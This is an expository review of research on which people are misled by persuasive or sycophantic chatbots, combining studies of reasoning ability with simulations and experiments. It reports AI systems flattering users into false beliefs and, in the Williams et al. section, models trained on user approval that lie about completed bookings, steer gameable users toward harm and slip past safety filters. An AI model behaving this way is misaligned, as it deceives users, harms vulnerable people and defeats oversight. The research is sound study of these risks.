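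Gordon Pennycook and David Rand attribute belief in invented news to a lack of reflection. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), they ran two studies in which 3,446 Americans rated the accuracy of real and invented headlines, laid out like Facebook posts, and took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. High scorers were no more willing than low scorers to believe invented headlines that flattered their side, though they should have been more willing if able reasoners defend it. Among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, the correlation between test score and belief in invented headlines that favoured Democrats was -0.25 in the first study and -0.20 in the second. Among people who preferred Trump, the correlation for invented headlines that favoured Republicans was -0.08 in the first study, too small to distinguish from chance, and -0.14 in the second.

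High scorers were also better at telling real headlines from invented ones, whichever party the headlines favoured. The overall correlations were 0.27 and 0.22, and shrank only a little after adjustment for age, gender, education and political conservatism. These correlations are real but modest. Even the larger one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in this ability, so many people did better or worse than their scores would suggest.

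Reflection was less closely related to what people said they would share. High scorers were less willing to share invented headlines, but also less willing to share most real ones. In the second study, they were hardly better than other participants at choosing true headlines over false ones to share, except among Clinton supporters looking at headlines that favoured Democrats.

A further analysis of the individual headlines suggests why reflection helped. High scorers gave lower accuracy ratings to headlines that a separate group had judged implausible, and higher ratings to plausible ones. How well a headline suited the reader's politics didn't predict this pattern. Most of the invented headlines were implausible, so doubting them was a good defence. It would work much less well against a false claim that sounds reasonable, and reflective people might even be somewhat more inclined to believe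 one. Pennycook and Rand's participants judged headlines without anyone arguing with them, so the study didn't test the effect of a chatbot that can adjust its claims until they sound reasonable. Pennycook told PsyPost (2018) that it was hard to say how far the results would generalise, since the study didn't take place on a real social media platform.

Kahan and colleagues included all three of the original CRT problems in their numeracy scale, so the two sides' tests of ability are too similar to explain the disagreement. The tasks differ more. Rejecting an absurd headline often takes only a moment's doubt, whereas reading the table correctly requires people to distrust an obvious answer and then do some arithmetic. People might be willing to question any headline, but to work through the table only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

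Attempts to replicate Kahan's result have mostly failed. Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure while testing a way to reduce bias. A guest post on Kahan's own site, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. The question was fair, because a study designed for another purpose may lack the sample or materials to find the effect even if it exists. Later failures are harder to dismiss on these grounds. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) set out its methods in advance and did not find the effect. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, did not find it either, but it used a different design and political setting, so its result is weaker evidence about Americans and guns.

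In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) took complaints about earlier replications into account and used a large sample drawn to represent the American public. They didn't find the effect either. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper on how the effect is supposed to work, lists several failed replications and describes the science as unsettled.

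Replication also wouldn't settle how to interpret the result. Someone who believes, on the basis of earlier evidence, that gun bans reduce crime has a good reason to check a table that seems to show the opposite, just as most people would recheck a bathroom scale that showed a ten-kilo gain overnight. People who are good at arithmetic will find the error when they check, so a partisan gap that grows with numeracy could appear even if nobody was protecting their identity.

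Evidence from science beliefs also supports the view that reasoning generally helps. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook studied a range of controversial scientific issues on which liberals and conservatives might be expected to disagree. They found little partisan disagreement on most of them, and better reasoners tended to hold more pro-science beliefs. Kahan could accept part of this, since his theory applies only to the rare issues on which people's positions have come to signal loyalty to their group. But if such issues are that rare, his theory explains little about most of what people ask a chatbot.

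The claim that reasoning ability makes partisan bias worse now looks doubtful, but that doesn't mean ability removes the bias. A finding of no association means that weak and strong reasoners showed about the same amount of bias.

### What the theories predict about chatbots

McGuire's account predicts that which people are easiest to persuade will depend on how difficult the message is. A chatbot that delivers one long technical argument should persuade middling and strong reasoners most, and letting people ask for simpler explanations should increase its effect mainly on weak reasoners. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning who is allowed to ask. The 1969 counterarguing explanation predicts that being allowed to ask will matter little. It also predicts that weak reasoners will be easier to persuade whenever the chatbot's argument has a flaw that a better reasoner would spot,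 and that the difference will narrow when the argument is sound.

The elaboration likelihood model's clearest prediction concerns need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking. If researchers replace a chatbot's good arguments with poor ones of the same length, persuasion should fall sharply among people who enjoy thinking and less among people who don't. Adding irrelevant facts or a confident expert tone should have more effect on people who dislike thinking. The link that Jones and colleagues found between low need for cognition and being persuaded would fit this prediction if their chatbot's fluency served as a cue. A chatbot whose false arguments are as good as its true ones could remove much of the advantage that people who enjoy thinking have.

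Pennycook and Rand's account implies that people with low CRT scores should accept more of a chatbot's false claims, regardless of which political side the claims favour. The difference should be largest for claims that a moment's thought would rule out, and should shrink or vanish as the false claims become more plausible. High scorers should also accept more of the plausible true claims, so they would benefit more from an accurate chatbot and be misled less by an inaccurate one.

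Kahan's account predicts no such general advantage on politically charged questions. Strong reasoners should be better at resisting a chatbot that argues against their side, and better at using one that agrees with them, because they can ask it for the evidence that would answer an opponent. After partisans on both sides had talked to the same chatbot, the gap between them would then be wider among stronger reasoners. If the replications are right, the gap should be about the same at every level of reasoning ability. On the herbal supplement, which is not a partisan issue, Kahan would expect the better reasoner to be the safer of the two.

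## Models and simulations of chatbots that please their users

Kahan's expectation about the herbal supplement assumes that both people see a fair sample of the evidence. A chatbot trained to please its users may not give them one, and several research groups have used mathematical models and simulations to study what happens when it doesn't. These methods can show that a chain of cause and effect is possible and which assumptions it needs, but not how often it happens to real people or which people it affects.

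### Five agreeable replies

Suppose someone thinks it 55% likely that a supplement can replace their blood pressure tablets, and asks a chatbot about it five times. Every reply supports the supplement. The user thinks the chatbot is a fair source, and judges that such a reply is 1.5 times as likely when the supplement works as when it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the user should multiply the odds that the supplement works by 1.5 after each reply.

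The odds start at 55 to 45, or about 1.22 to 1. Each reply multiplies them by 1.5, so one reply raises them to 1.83 to 1, a belief of 65%. After five replies they are 1.22 × 1.5⁵, or about 9.3 to 1, and the user is 90% sure. Six more replies would take the user past 99%.

The user's arithmetic is correct, but the multiplier of 1.5 is wrong. A chatbot that agrees whatever the truth is will agree just as often when the supplement is useless as when it works, so the right multiplier is 1 and the user should still be at 55%. For a chatbot that flatters half the time and answers honestly otherwise, the right multiplier is between 1 and 1.5. Suppose an honest reply supports the supplement 60% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Flattery raises those figures to 80% and 70%, a ratio of only 1.14, so five supportive replies should leave the user at about 70%.

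Even perfect reasoning doesn't protect a user who mistakes evidence the chatbot has selected for a fair sample. The user doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its replies, and skill with logic or numbers doesn't supply that information. A good reasoner might suspect the chatbot sooner, but that is a separate assumption that would need its own evidence.

### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

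In February 2026, Chandra and colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington published a fuller model of the same problem. They wanted to explain delusional spiralling, in which someone grows increasingly confident of a false belief over a long exchange with a chatbot that keeps confirming it. According to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, they were the first to formally study flattery's role in it.

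Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation vaccines are safe, but the user starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in line with their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous will say so about 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts that the user can't see, much like two headlines from that day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger.
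3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the rate of sycophancy, it chooses whatever report will most strengthen the user's belief in the opinion they have just voiced, and it may invent the report. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial. A report of danger multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a report of safety divides them by 1.5.

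This chatbot flatters users whether they think vaccines are safe or dangerous. It has no goal of convincing anyone that they are dangerous, and it plans only its next reply. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds. The threshold represents the point where someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment. A user who starts at 50% has to hear 12 more reports of danger than of safety to reach it.

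The team simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, as expected, because under these settings the chance of reports of danger ever getting 12 ahead is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. Spirals were significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, and they kept rising with the rate until, at 1, half of the users spiralled. At that rate, the chatbot's reports did not depend on the facts, so a user was equally likely to end up sure of the truth or the falsehood. Sample conversations at a rate of 0.8 split in the same way, with some users soon confident that vaccines were safe and others that they were dangerous.

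To separate the effect of flattery from that of false information, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented reports at random, regardless of what the user had said. This caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot did at every rate above zero. Random falsehoods tend to cancel out, while a flattering chatbot's falsehoods favor the opinion the user already leans toward, which makes the user more likely to voice it again and receive more falsehoods that support it.

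Chandra and colleagues chose the model's settings arbitrarily, though they tried to keep them plausible, so the figure of one half is not a forecast for real chatbots. They report that other settings change how many users spiral but not how the conditions compare. The Decoder also cautions that the model reduces complicated beliefs to a question with two answers.

### Why honesty and warnings only partly work

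Preventing the chatbot from making things up made spirals less common, but even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1 there were significantly more of them than with an impartial chatbot. In this version the chatbot always reports a real fact, but when it flatters, it reports whichever of two facts suits the user.

Suppose a user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous. In the model, an impartial chatbot will give this user a fact that points to danger 40% of the time. A chatbot that always flatters but never lies can do so whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Since this is more than half, the user's belief in the danger will tend to grow. A chatbot that can invent facts can agree every time, so it needs to flatter much less often to have the same effect. Most of its replies to this user will point to danger once it flatters more than about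 17% of the time, compared with about 42% for the truthful chatbot. Below those rates, a spiral can still happen by chance, and flattery makes it more likely.

Most real topics involve far more than two facts. If a truthful chatbot had ten to choose from, with the same odds for each, then more than 99% of the time it could find at least one that pointed to danger. A rule against false statements might therefore achieve less than it does in the simulation on subjects with a large and mixed literature, such as diet or vaccine side effects.

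The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, and who starts out treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, this user revises their beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot together. On average, the warning worked. Users learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was, and those with a very sycophantic one discounted what it told them, so their belief about vaccines stayed near 50%.

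At every sycophancy rate, at most about 1.5% of informed users spiralled, compared with up to half of unsuspecting users. But informed users still spiralled significantly more often at rates between 0.1 and 0.5 than with an impartial chatbot. Moderate flattery is hard to tell from honest agreement, because a run of agreeable replies could also mean that the user is right. Constant flattery is easier to spot, and the number of spirals fell from a rate of 0.6 upwards.

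Chandra and colleagues conclude that warnings help but are not a complete cure. This understates their result a little, because in their model knowing about the flattery removes nearly all of the danger. Anyone who is 99% sure of something should expect to be wrong about once in a hundred times, even with an honest source. More exactly, a user who starts at 50% and understands how the source works will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one case in 99, averaged over all the rates of flattery the model allows for. The informed user fits this description, so most of the remaining spirals are errors that anyone who is 99% sure should expect. They would still matter in a product with a billion users, as Chandra and colleagues point out.

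A warning may not do as much for real people as it does for the simulated user, who considers every possible rate of sycophancy and perfectly updates how likely each one is after every message. Nobody does this. The Decoder mentions a man who recognised that his chatbot was flattering him but came to believe it anyway.

The remedies also combine less well than one might expect. For informed users, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions, so users take longer to catch on.

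### No weaker reasoners in the models

Every user in these simulations reasons perfectly. The unsuspecting user and the informed one differ only in what they assume about the chatbot, so the simulations can't be used to test whether a weaker reasoner would spiral more often. According to The Decoder, Chandra and colleagues regard their result as an upper limit on how robust people can be and expect real people to do worse.

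That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the model, because people's reasoning can err in more than one direction. Someone who underreacts to evidence, giving each reply about the supplement half the weight that Bayes' rule requires, would be 77% sure after five replies instead of 90%. That is closer to the right answer, but only by accident. Someone who forgets having heard an argument and counts it again would end up above 90%. Chandra and colleagues simulated neither kind of person, and we don't know which error is more common among people who do badly on reasoning tests.

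*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models an ideal reasoner who tells a chatbot a hypothesis. The chatbot supplies examples as if that hypothesis were true, and the reasoner mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that, across a whole population of such users, the average belief in each hypothesis does not change, but each individual becomes surer of whatever they first proposed. A researcher who looked only at the average shift in opinion could therefore miss the effect. To detect it, they would need to record how confident people were and which way each person leaned at the start.

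Batista and Griffiths's argument does not assume that users are prone to confirmation bias or wishful thinking. They also tested it on 557 people, who discovered a hidden number rule 5.9% of the time with an ordinary chatbot and 29.5% of the time when they saw unselected examples. The study reports no measure of participants' reasoning ability.

Later models let users differ, though in other respects. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares people who correctly estimate how far a chatbot leans their way with people who underestimate it. Two users start with opposite views, a distance D apart, and both put weight w on the chatbot's advice. The chatbot shifts its message by β towards each user's side, and each of them corrects for a shift of b. The gap between them then changes by

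w × [2(β − b) − D]

Suppose the gap is 10 points, the weight is 0.5 and the chatbot leans 4 points each way. If both users expect the full 4 points, the advice halves the gap to 5. If they expect only 1 point, the gap shrinks to 8. If the chatbot leans 6 points and they expect no lean at all, the gap widens to 11. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* calls users who underestimate the lean "naive", meaning that they are mistaken about the chatbot, so even a very intelligent person who had never heard of sycophancy would count as naive.

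Users may also fail to check a chatbot's answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models people who check an answer less when it is close to what they already expected. A chatbot that does best by avoiding checks will therefore shift its answers towards the user's expectations. Under some conditions, checking only the surprising answers is the best policy even for a perfect Bayesian with limited time, so this model, too, produces sycophancy without any weakness in the user's reasoning.

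Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, come closest to including differences in reasoning. They built on Chandra's work and describe a user's belief by its log-odds H, which is zero at 50% and positive when the user favours the delusion. For a user with no prior leaning either way, H changes over time according to

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the feedback from the chatbot. Its strength, a, is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards 50%, with a strength that depends on r. If a is less than 2r, the user returns to 50%. If a is greater than 2r, 50% becomes unstable and the user settles on one side or the other.

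With r at 0.5, the tipping point is a = 1. If the chatbot's echo has a strength of 1.5, a user whose love of flattery is 0.5 has an a of 0.75 and drifts back to doubt. A user whose love of flattery is 0.8 has an a of 1.2 and settles at about 74% confidence in one of the two views. A modest difference in love of flattery can thus determine whether a user recovers. Users who already lean towards the delusion are more likely to settle on that side. Strong enough outside evidence can bring a trapped user back, provided that the chatbot doesn't choose the evidence.

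Ghosh and colleagues describe the pull towards the middle, r, as the user's "natural logical reasoning (or inherent skepticism)". In their equations, r is the rate at which a person drifts between the two views when no chatbot is involved, and they don't tie it to any test score. The model therefore doesn't show that weaker reasoners reach the tipping point sooner. They also chose a simple form for the chatbot's influence to keep the mathematics manageable. The tipping point is a property of that equation, and nobody has yet looked for it in people.

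All of these models may also leave out part of what sustains a spiral. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how people and chatbots influence each other in conversation. They reinforced each other's delusional statements, but the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier statements on its later ones. Chandra's chatbot has no memory of its earlier statements and responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced. When a real user begins to doubt a belief, the chatbot may keep defending it because it has defended it before.

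### Training on approval, and who gets the harmful replies

Chandra and colleagues set the rate of sycophancy themselves and gave every user the same chatbot. In work first posted in November 2024 and published in 2025, Williams and colleagues studied how such behaviour could develop in training and whether a model trained on user approval would treat all its users alike.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round of further training, the model held thousands of short conversations with simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They adjusted the model to make replies like the best-rated ones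 more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the adjusted model until the ratings stopped rising.

The conversations took place in four settings: a therapy-like chat, a booking service whose tool always failed, requests for advice about something risky, and political questions. At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies in at least some circumstances. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant learned to claim that it had made reservations when it hadn't. In the advice setting, the trained model encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of Llama, developed similar behaviour.

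Not everyone in a therapy-like chat would reward encouragement to drink or steal, so Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed a harmful urge, and the others rewarded sound advice. The model received a short note about each user's background and character. It learned to target gameable users even when they were only 2% of the total.

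In one test, the researchers gave the trained model the same message from a restaurant owner twice, each time with a different note about him. He wrote that his temper was driving away his staff and straining his marriage. When the note described him as open to feedback, the model praised his honesty and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When the note said he believed the chatbot was infallible, the model told him that his staff and family were the problem and that he should shout at them more.

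Although the notes portrayed gameable users as gullible, Williams and colleagues point out that these users weren't gullible in how they gave ratings. They rewarded the chatbot only for endorsing what they already wanted to do. The training exploited this habit of rewarding agreement. People could have or lack that habit however well they reason, depending on whether they enjoy agreement or value frank advice.

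In further experiments, half the users were gameable, and the content of the notes mattered little. In one, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful. In the hardest versions, there were no notes and the users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the model had to identify the gameable users during the conversation. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

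A model can use a trait as a cue if people with that trait tend to reward bad replies, even if the trait itself doesn't make them vulnerable. If weaker reasoners reward bad advice more often, and a model can recognise their messages, training on approval could teach it to give bad advice to them in particular. Nobody has tested either condition in this setting.

The result for 2% gameable users also depended on clear notes. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. It then raises expected approval only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a slight cue is enough. If 2% are, the cue must be at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A detailed memory of past conversations might provide such a cue, but a few clumsy sentences probably wouldn't.

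Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data in some runs, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the therapy-like setting, the model still learned from borderline conversations that the filter let through, and then produced replies far worse than any of them. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about reservations and began to talk people out of booking, for instance by suggesting they might find a film festival's subtitles tiring. The filter was less likely to catch this than the lies, and users are also less likely to notice it.

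Ordinary safety tests didn't reveal the problem. On standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training. Mixing in safety examples improved some scores without making the model much safer. An average over typical users reveals little about replies that only a few receive. Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have helped much either. When the researchers had it write out its thoughts before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being in the user's interest.

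Williams and colleagues admit that their settings were partly unrealistic. They did not repeat the training with real people, which they expected to be very costly and ethically difficult. They cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human annotators' judgements had similar effects on real people when less was at stake. But a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so the study doesn't show whether training would single out particular users.

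Williams and colleagues also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots urging vulnerable people towards serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. The pattern fits their findings, but those platforms also offer companionship and may attract more people already in distress.

Nobody seems to have tested such targeting on real users since. A company that trains its chatbot on customers' ratings could do so fairly cheaply by giving volunteers a short reasoning test and comparing the replies that low and high scorers received before and after an update.

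## Experiments on problems with a right answer

Experiments on people can show whether chatbots mislead weaker reasoners more than stronger ones, which simulations can't. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which a chatbot gave right or wrong answers to puzzles, and they gave every participant a short intelligence test. They were looking for cognitive surrender, the act of taking an AI's answer as one's own without checking it.

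### Right and wrong advice on the same puzzles

In the first study, 359 people each tried seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in a university laboratory. A third of them worked alone. The rest had a GPT-4o chat window beside each problem, which they could use freely or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen problems and the intuitive wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. On a problem like the one about the athletics team's medals, it would sometimes have argued for 20 instead of the correct answer, 15.

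People who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People who could use the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those figures include the nearly half of problems on which they never opened the chat. When they did consult the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% of consultations in which people followed the chatbot's wrong answer overstates the damage, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. Someone who thought of 20 medals and then got 20 from the chatbot counts as having followed it. Comparing chatbot users with people who worked alone gives a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall, and people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the problems where its answer was wrong. If an unopened chat window does no harm,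 each consultation lowered the chance of a right answer by about 27 percentage points on average (14.3 divided by 0.528).

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Chatbot users who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. A person who checked the chatbot's explanation and missed the flaw looks the same in the data as one who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The results show how often people adopted bad answers, but the claim that they did so without checking is partly an interpretation.

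The second study, of 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per problem. On one problem that everyone did without the chatbot, 32.6% of the people with the time limit answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of those with unlimited time. Correct advice more than made up for the lost time. Time-limited participants who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of problems right when its advice was correct, but only 12.1% when its advice was wrong.

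### Who followed the bad advice

The table shows how the odds of each outcome change when a person scores one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence, need for cognition or trust in AI. A figure of 2 means the odds double, and 0.5 means they halve.

| Trait | Right answer despite wrong advice (first study) | Following wrong advice (first study) | Following advice in general (second study) |
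|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fluid intelligence | 1.96 | 0.23 | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Need for cognition | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | 0.36 | 3.47 | 2.51 |

In the first study, people with higher fluid intelligence were more likely to get problems right despite wrong advice, and more likely to reject that advice after asking for it. The second effect is large. If one person has an 80% chance of following a wrong answer, an otherwise similar person who scores one standard deviation higher would have about a 48% chance, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 64%.

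People high in need for cognition also got more problems right when the chatbot's advice was wrong, but once they had consulted it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. They avoided some bad advice by opening the chat less often. Enjoying hard thinking seems to have made them more inclined to solve the problems themselves.

In the second study, neither trait predicted whether people followed the chatbot, while trust in AI still did. This is weak evidence against the earlier result for fluid intelligence, because the analysis seems to have covered how often people followed advice overall. A good judge of advice should follow more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and these differences can cancel out. If half the answers are correct, a person who follows 95% of the correct ones and 55% of the wrong ones has the same overall rate, 75%, as a person who follows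 75% of both.

Shaw and Nave then combined the three studies and a small extra online sample, for a total of 1,372 people. The odds of a right answer were about 16 times as high with correct advice as with wrong advice. Each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence multiplied that ratio by 0.69, each one of need for cognition by 0.83, and each one of trust in AI by 2.81. The ratio would therefore be about 11 for someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence, 13 for someone equally high in need for cognition and 45 for someone equally high in trust. At two standard deviations above average in fluid intelligence, roughly the top 2% of people, it would still be nearly 8. The quality of the advice affected weaker reasoners more, but it also affected strong reasoners a great deal.

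The result for trust is less certain than its size suggests. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led some to report trusting it. The intelligence test came last, so a bored participant might have copied the chatbot's answers and then rushed the test, which would make low scorers look more deferential than they are.

### Better judgement of advice, or less need for it

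A simpler explanation for the intelligence result is that able people solve more of the problems on their own. Suppose two people consult the chatbot about every problem and copy its answer whenever they are stuck. If one can solve 70% of the problems alone and the other 20%, the first will follow the chatbot's wrong answers 30% of the time and the second 80% of the time. The stronger reasoner gets more problems right and rejects more bad advice, although neither has judged the advice.

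The pooled result doesn't rule this out either. Both people get everything right with correct advice, so the quality of the advice makes a difference of 30 points to the stronger reasoner and 80 to the weaker one. This is the pattern Shaw and Nave found.

One of their breakdowns offers some support for the simpler explanation. When people had consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they adopted the answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and got the problem right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time. So nearly three-quarters of the rejections came from people who got the problem right. But some of them may have worked the problem out because they already doubted the chatbot.

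Weaker reasoners made more mistakes whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters a lot for applying the result elsewhere. A strong reasoner can work out the number of medals, but can't tell by reasoning alone whether a herbal supplement replaces blood pressure tablets. If intelligence protects people by giving them their own answer, it should protect them much less on questions that depend on specialist facts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could record everyone's answer before any advice arrives, then compare strong and weak reasoners only on the problems they initially got wrong.

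### When it makes sense to defer

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender can be rational, since deferring to a system that is better than oneself may be the best policy. Their figures support this more strongly than the word "surrender" suggests. In the first study, the chatbot was right about half the time. People with the chatbot got about 51% of the problems right, averaged over correct and wrong advice, while people working alone got 45.8% right.

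Weaker reasoners had the most to gain from following the chatbot. Copying every answer would give a score of 50%, which is an improvement for someone who would solve 20% of the problems alone but a loss for someone who would solve 80%. Participants also could not have known that this chatbot had instructions to make mistakes, and many would have had good experiences with ChatGPT. It may therefore be sensible for a weak reasoner to follow a generally reliable chatbot, even though this habit makes them more likely to accept its mistakes.

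This defence works less well in the third study, in which 450 people recruited online did the problems. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right, so after a few problems they could see that the chatbot often made mistakes. They became better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. But they still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers, even though wrong answers earned them nothing.

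Money and feedback also improved people's unaided work, from 42.4% right to 64.2%. With wrong advice available, the rewarded group got 45.5% right, about 19 points below its unaided score. The other group got 30.7%, about 12 points below its own. The rewarded group made fewer mistakes in total, but wrong advice did not lower its score any less. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and feedback together, so the study can't show which of them helped. The figures are averages over all participants, so they also don't show whether weaker reasoners benefited as much as stronger ones.

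### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

In November 2026, Jones and colleagues reported four experiments that separated feedback from payment and recorded people's own answers first. The experiments included no reasoning test, so most of the results concern people in general.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser told to argue for a particular answer. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged little more than one in the first experiment. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. The table gives those rates for AI advisers in conversation.

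| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: participant usually sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

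With feedback, people learned to discount a bad adviser, although 61% of the unsure students in the first experiment still followed the advice of one that had just been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question, and the students began about 95% sure of the right answer. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier question still persuaded nearly half of them to abandon the right answer.

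The students who got no feedback had some ability to spot bad arguments. In the second experiment, over the first four conversations, they switched to the adviser's answer 53% of the time if the adviser was never right and 83% of the time if it was always right. But those who had resisted false claims did not go on to distrust the adviser that made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

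People also trusted the AI adviser from the start. In the fourth experiment, when it disagreed with participants on the first question, it persuaded them 83% of the time. Good advice could raise that rate only a little, so experience mostly gave people reasons to trust the adviser less. Human advisers, who were other participants, started with a much lower rate and gained almost nothing from a good record. On the last question, they persuaded people 51% of the time if they had always been right and 45% if they had been right half the time.

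People also could not tell why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, students who had used the adviser that was never right rated it about as likely to be mistaken as to have been instructed to mislead them. This matters because someone who thinks bad advice was an honest mistake may keep trusting the same chatbot about other things.

People who can solve a problem can check an adviser's answer themselves, so reasoning ability might partly substitute for feedback. If so, stronger reasoners would have an advantage on puzzles but much less of one on medical or financial questions, where the truth may take years to emerge. Adding a measure of reasoning ability to Jones and colleagues' design could test this idea.

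### True claims, flattery and the dislike of thinking

Some people hope that truth will limit the harm chatbots can do, because false claims are harder to defend. A truth advantage is the extra success a persuader has when arguing for something true. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. In these conversations, AI advisers changed people's answers 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood.

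The advantage of truth grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. The increase came mostly from people whose first answer was right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the adviser's chance of changing their minds fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Being right therefore helped protect people who were confident, but gave almost no protection to people who were unsure, who are presumably the most likely to ask for advice.

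Conversation seems to have been necessary for the truth to have an advantage. When the adviser stated an answer without giving reasons, people were about as likely to accept a false one as a true one. Defending a false answer can expose contradictions, and some of the AI advisers conceded. This happened in 8% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to argue for the truth. Without these concessions, the overall truth advantage in the pooled comparison fell just short of statistical significance, although it still grew with people's confidence.

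Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found no consistent truth advantage. In their study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued for or against it, and the chatbot could substantially shift beliefs in both directions. Participants had chosen theories they were uncertain about, so the result fits the pattern that Jones and colleagues found among people with little confidence. Neither comparison shows whether truth has a larger advantage with better reasoners, as one would expect if they are better at noticing contradictions.

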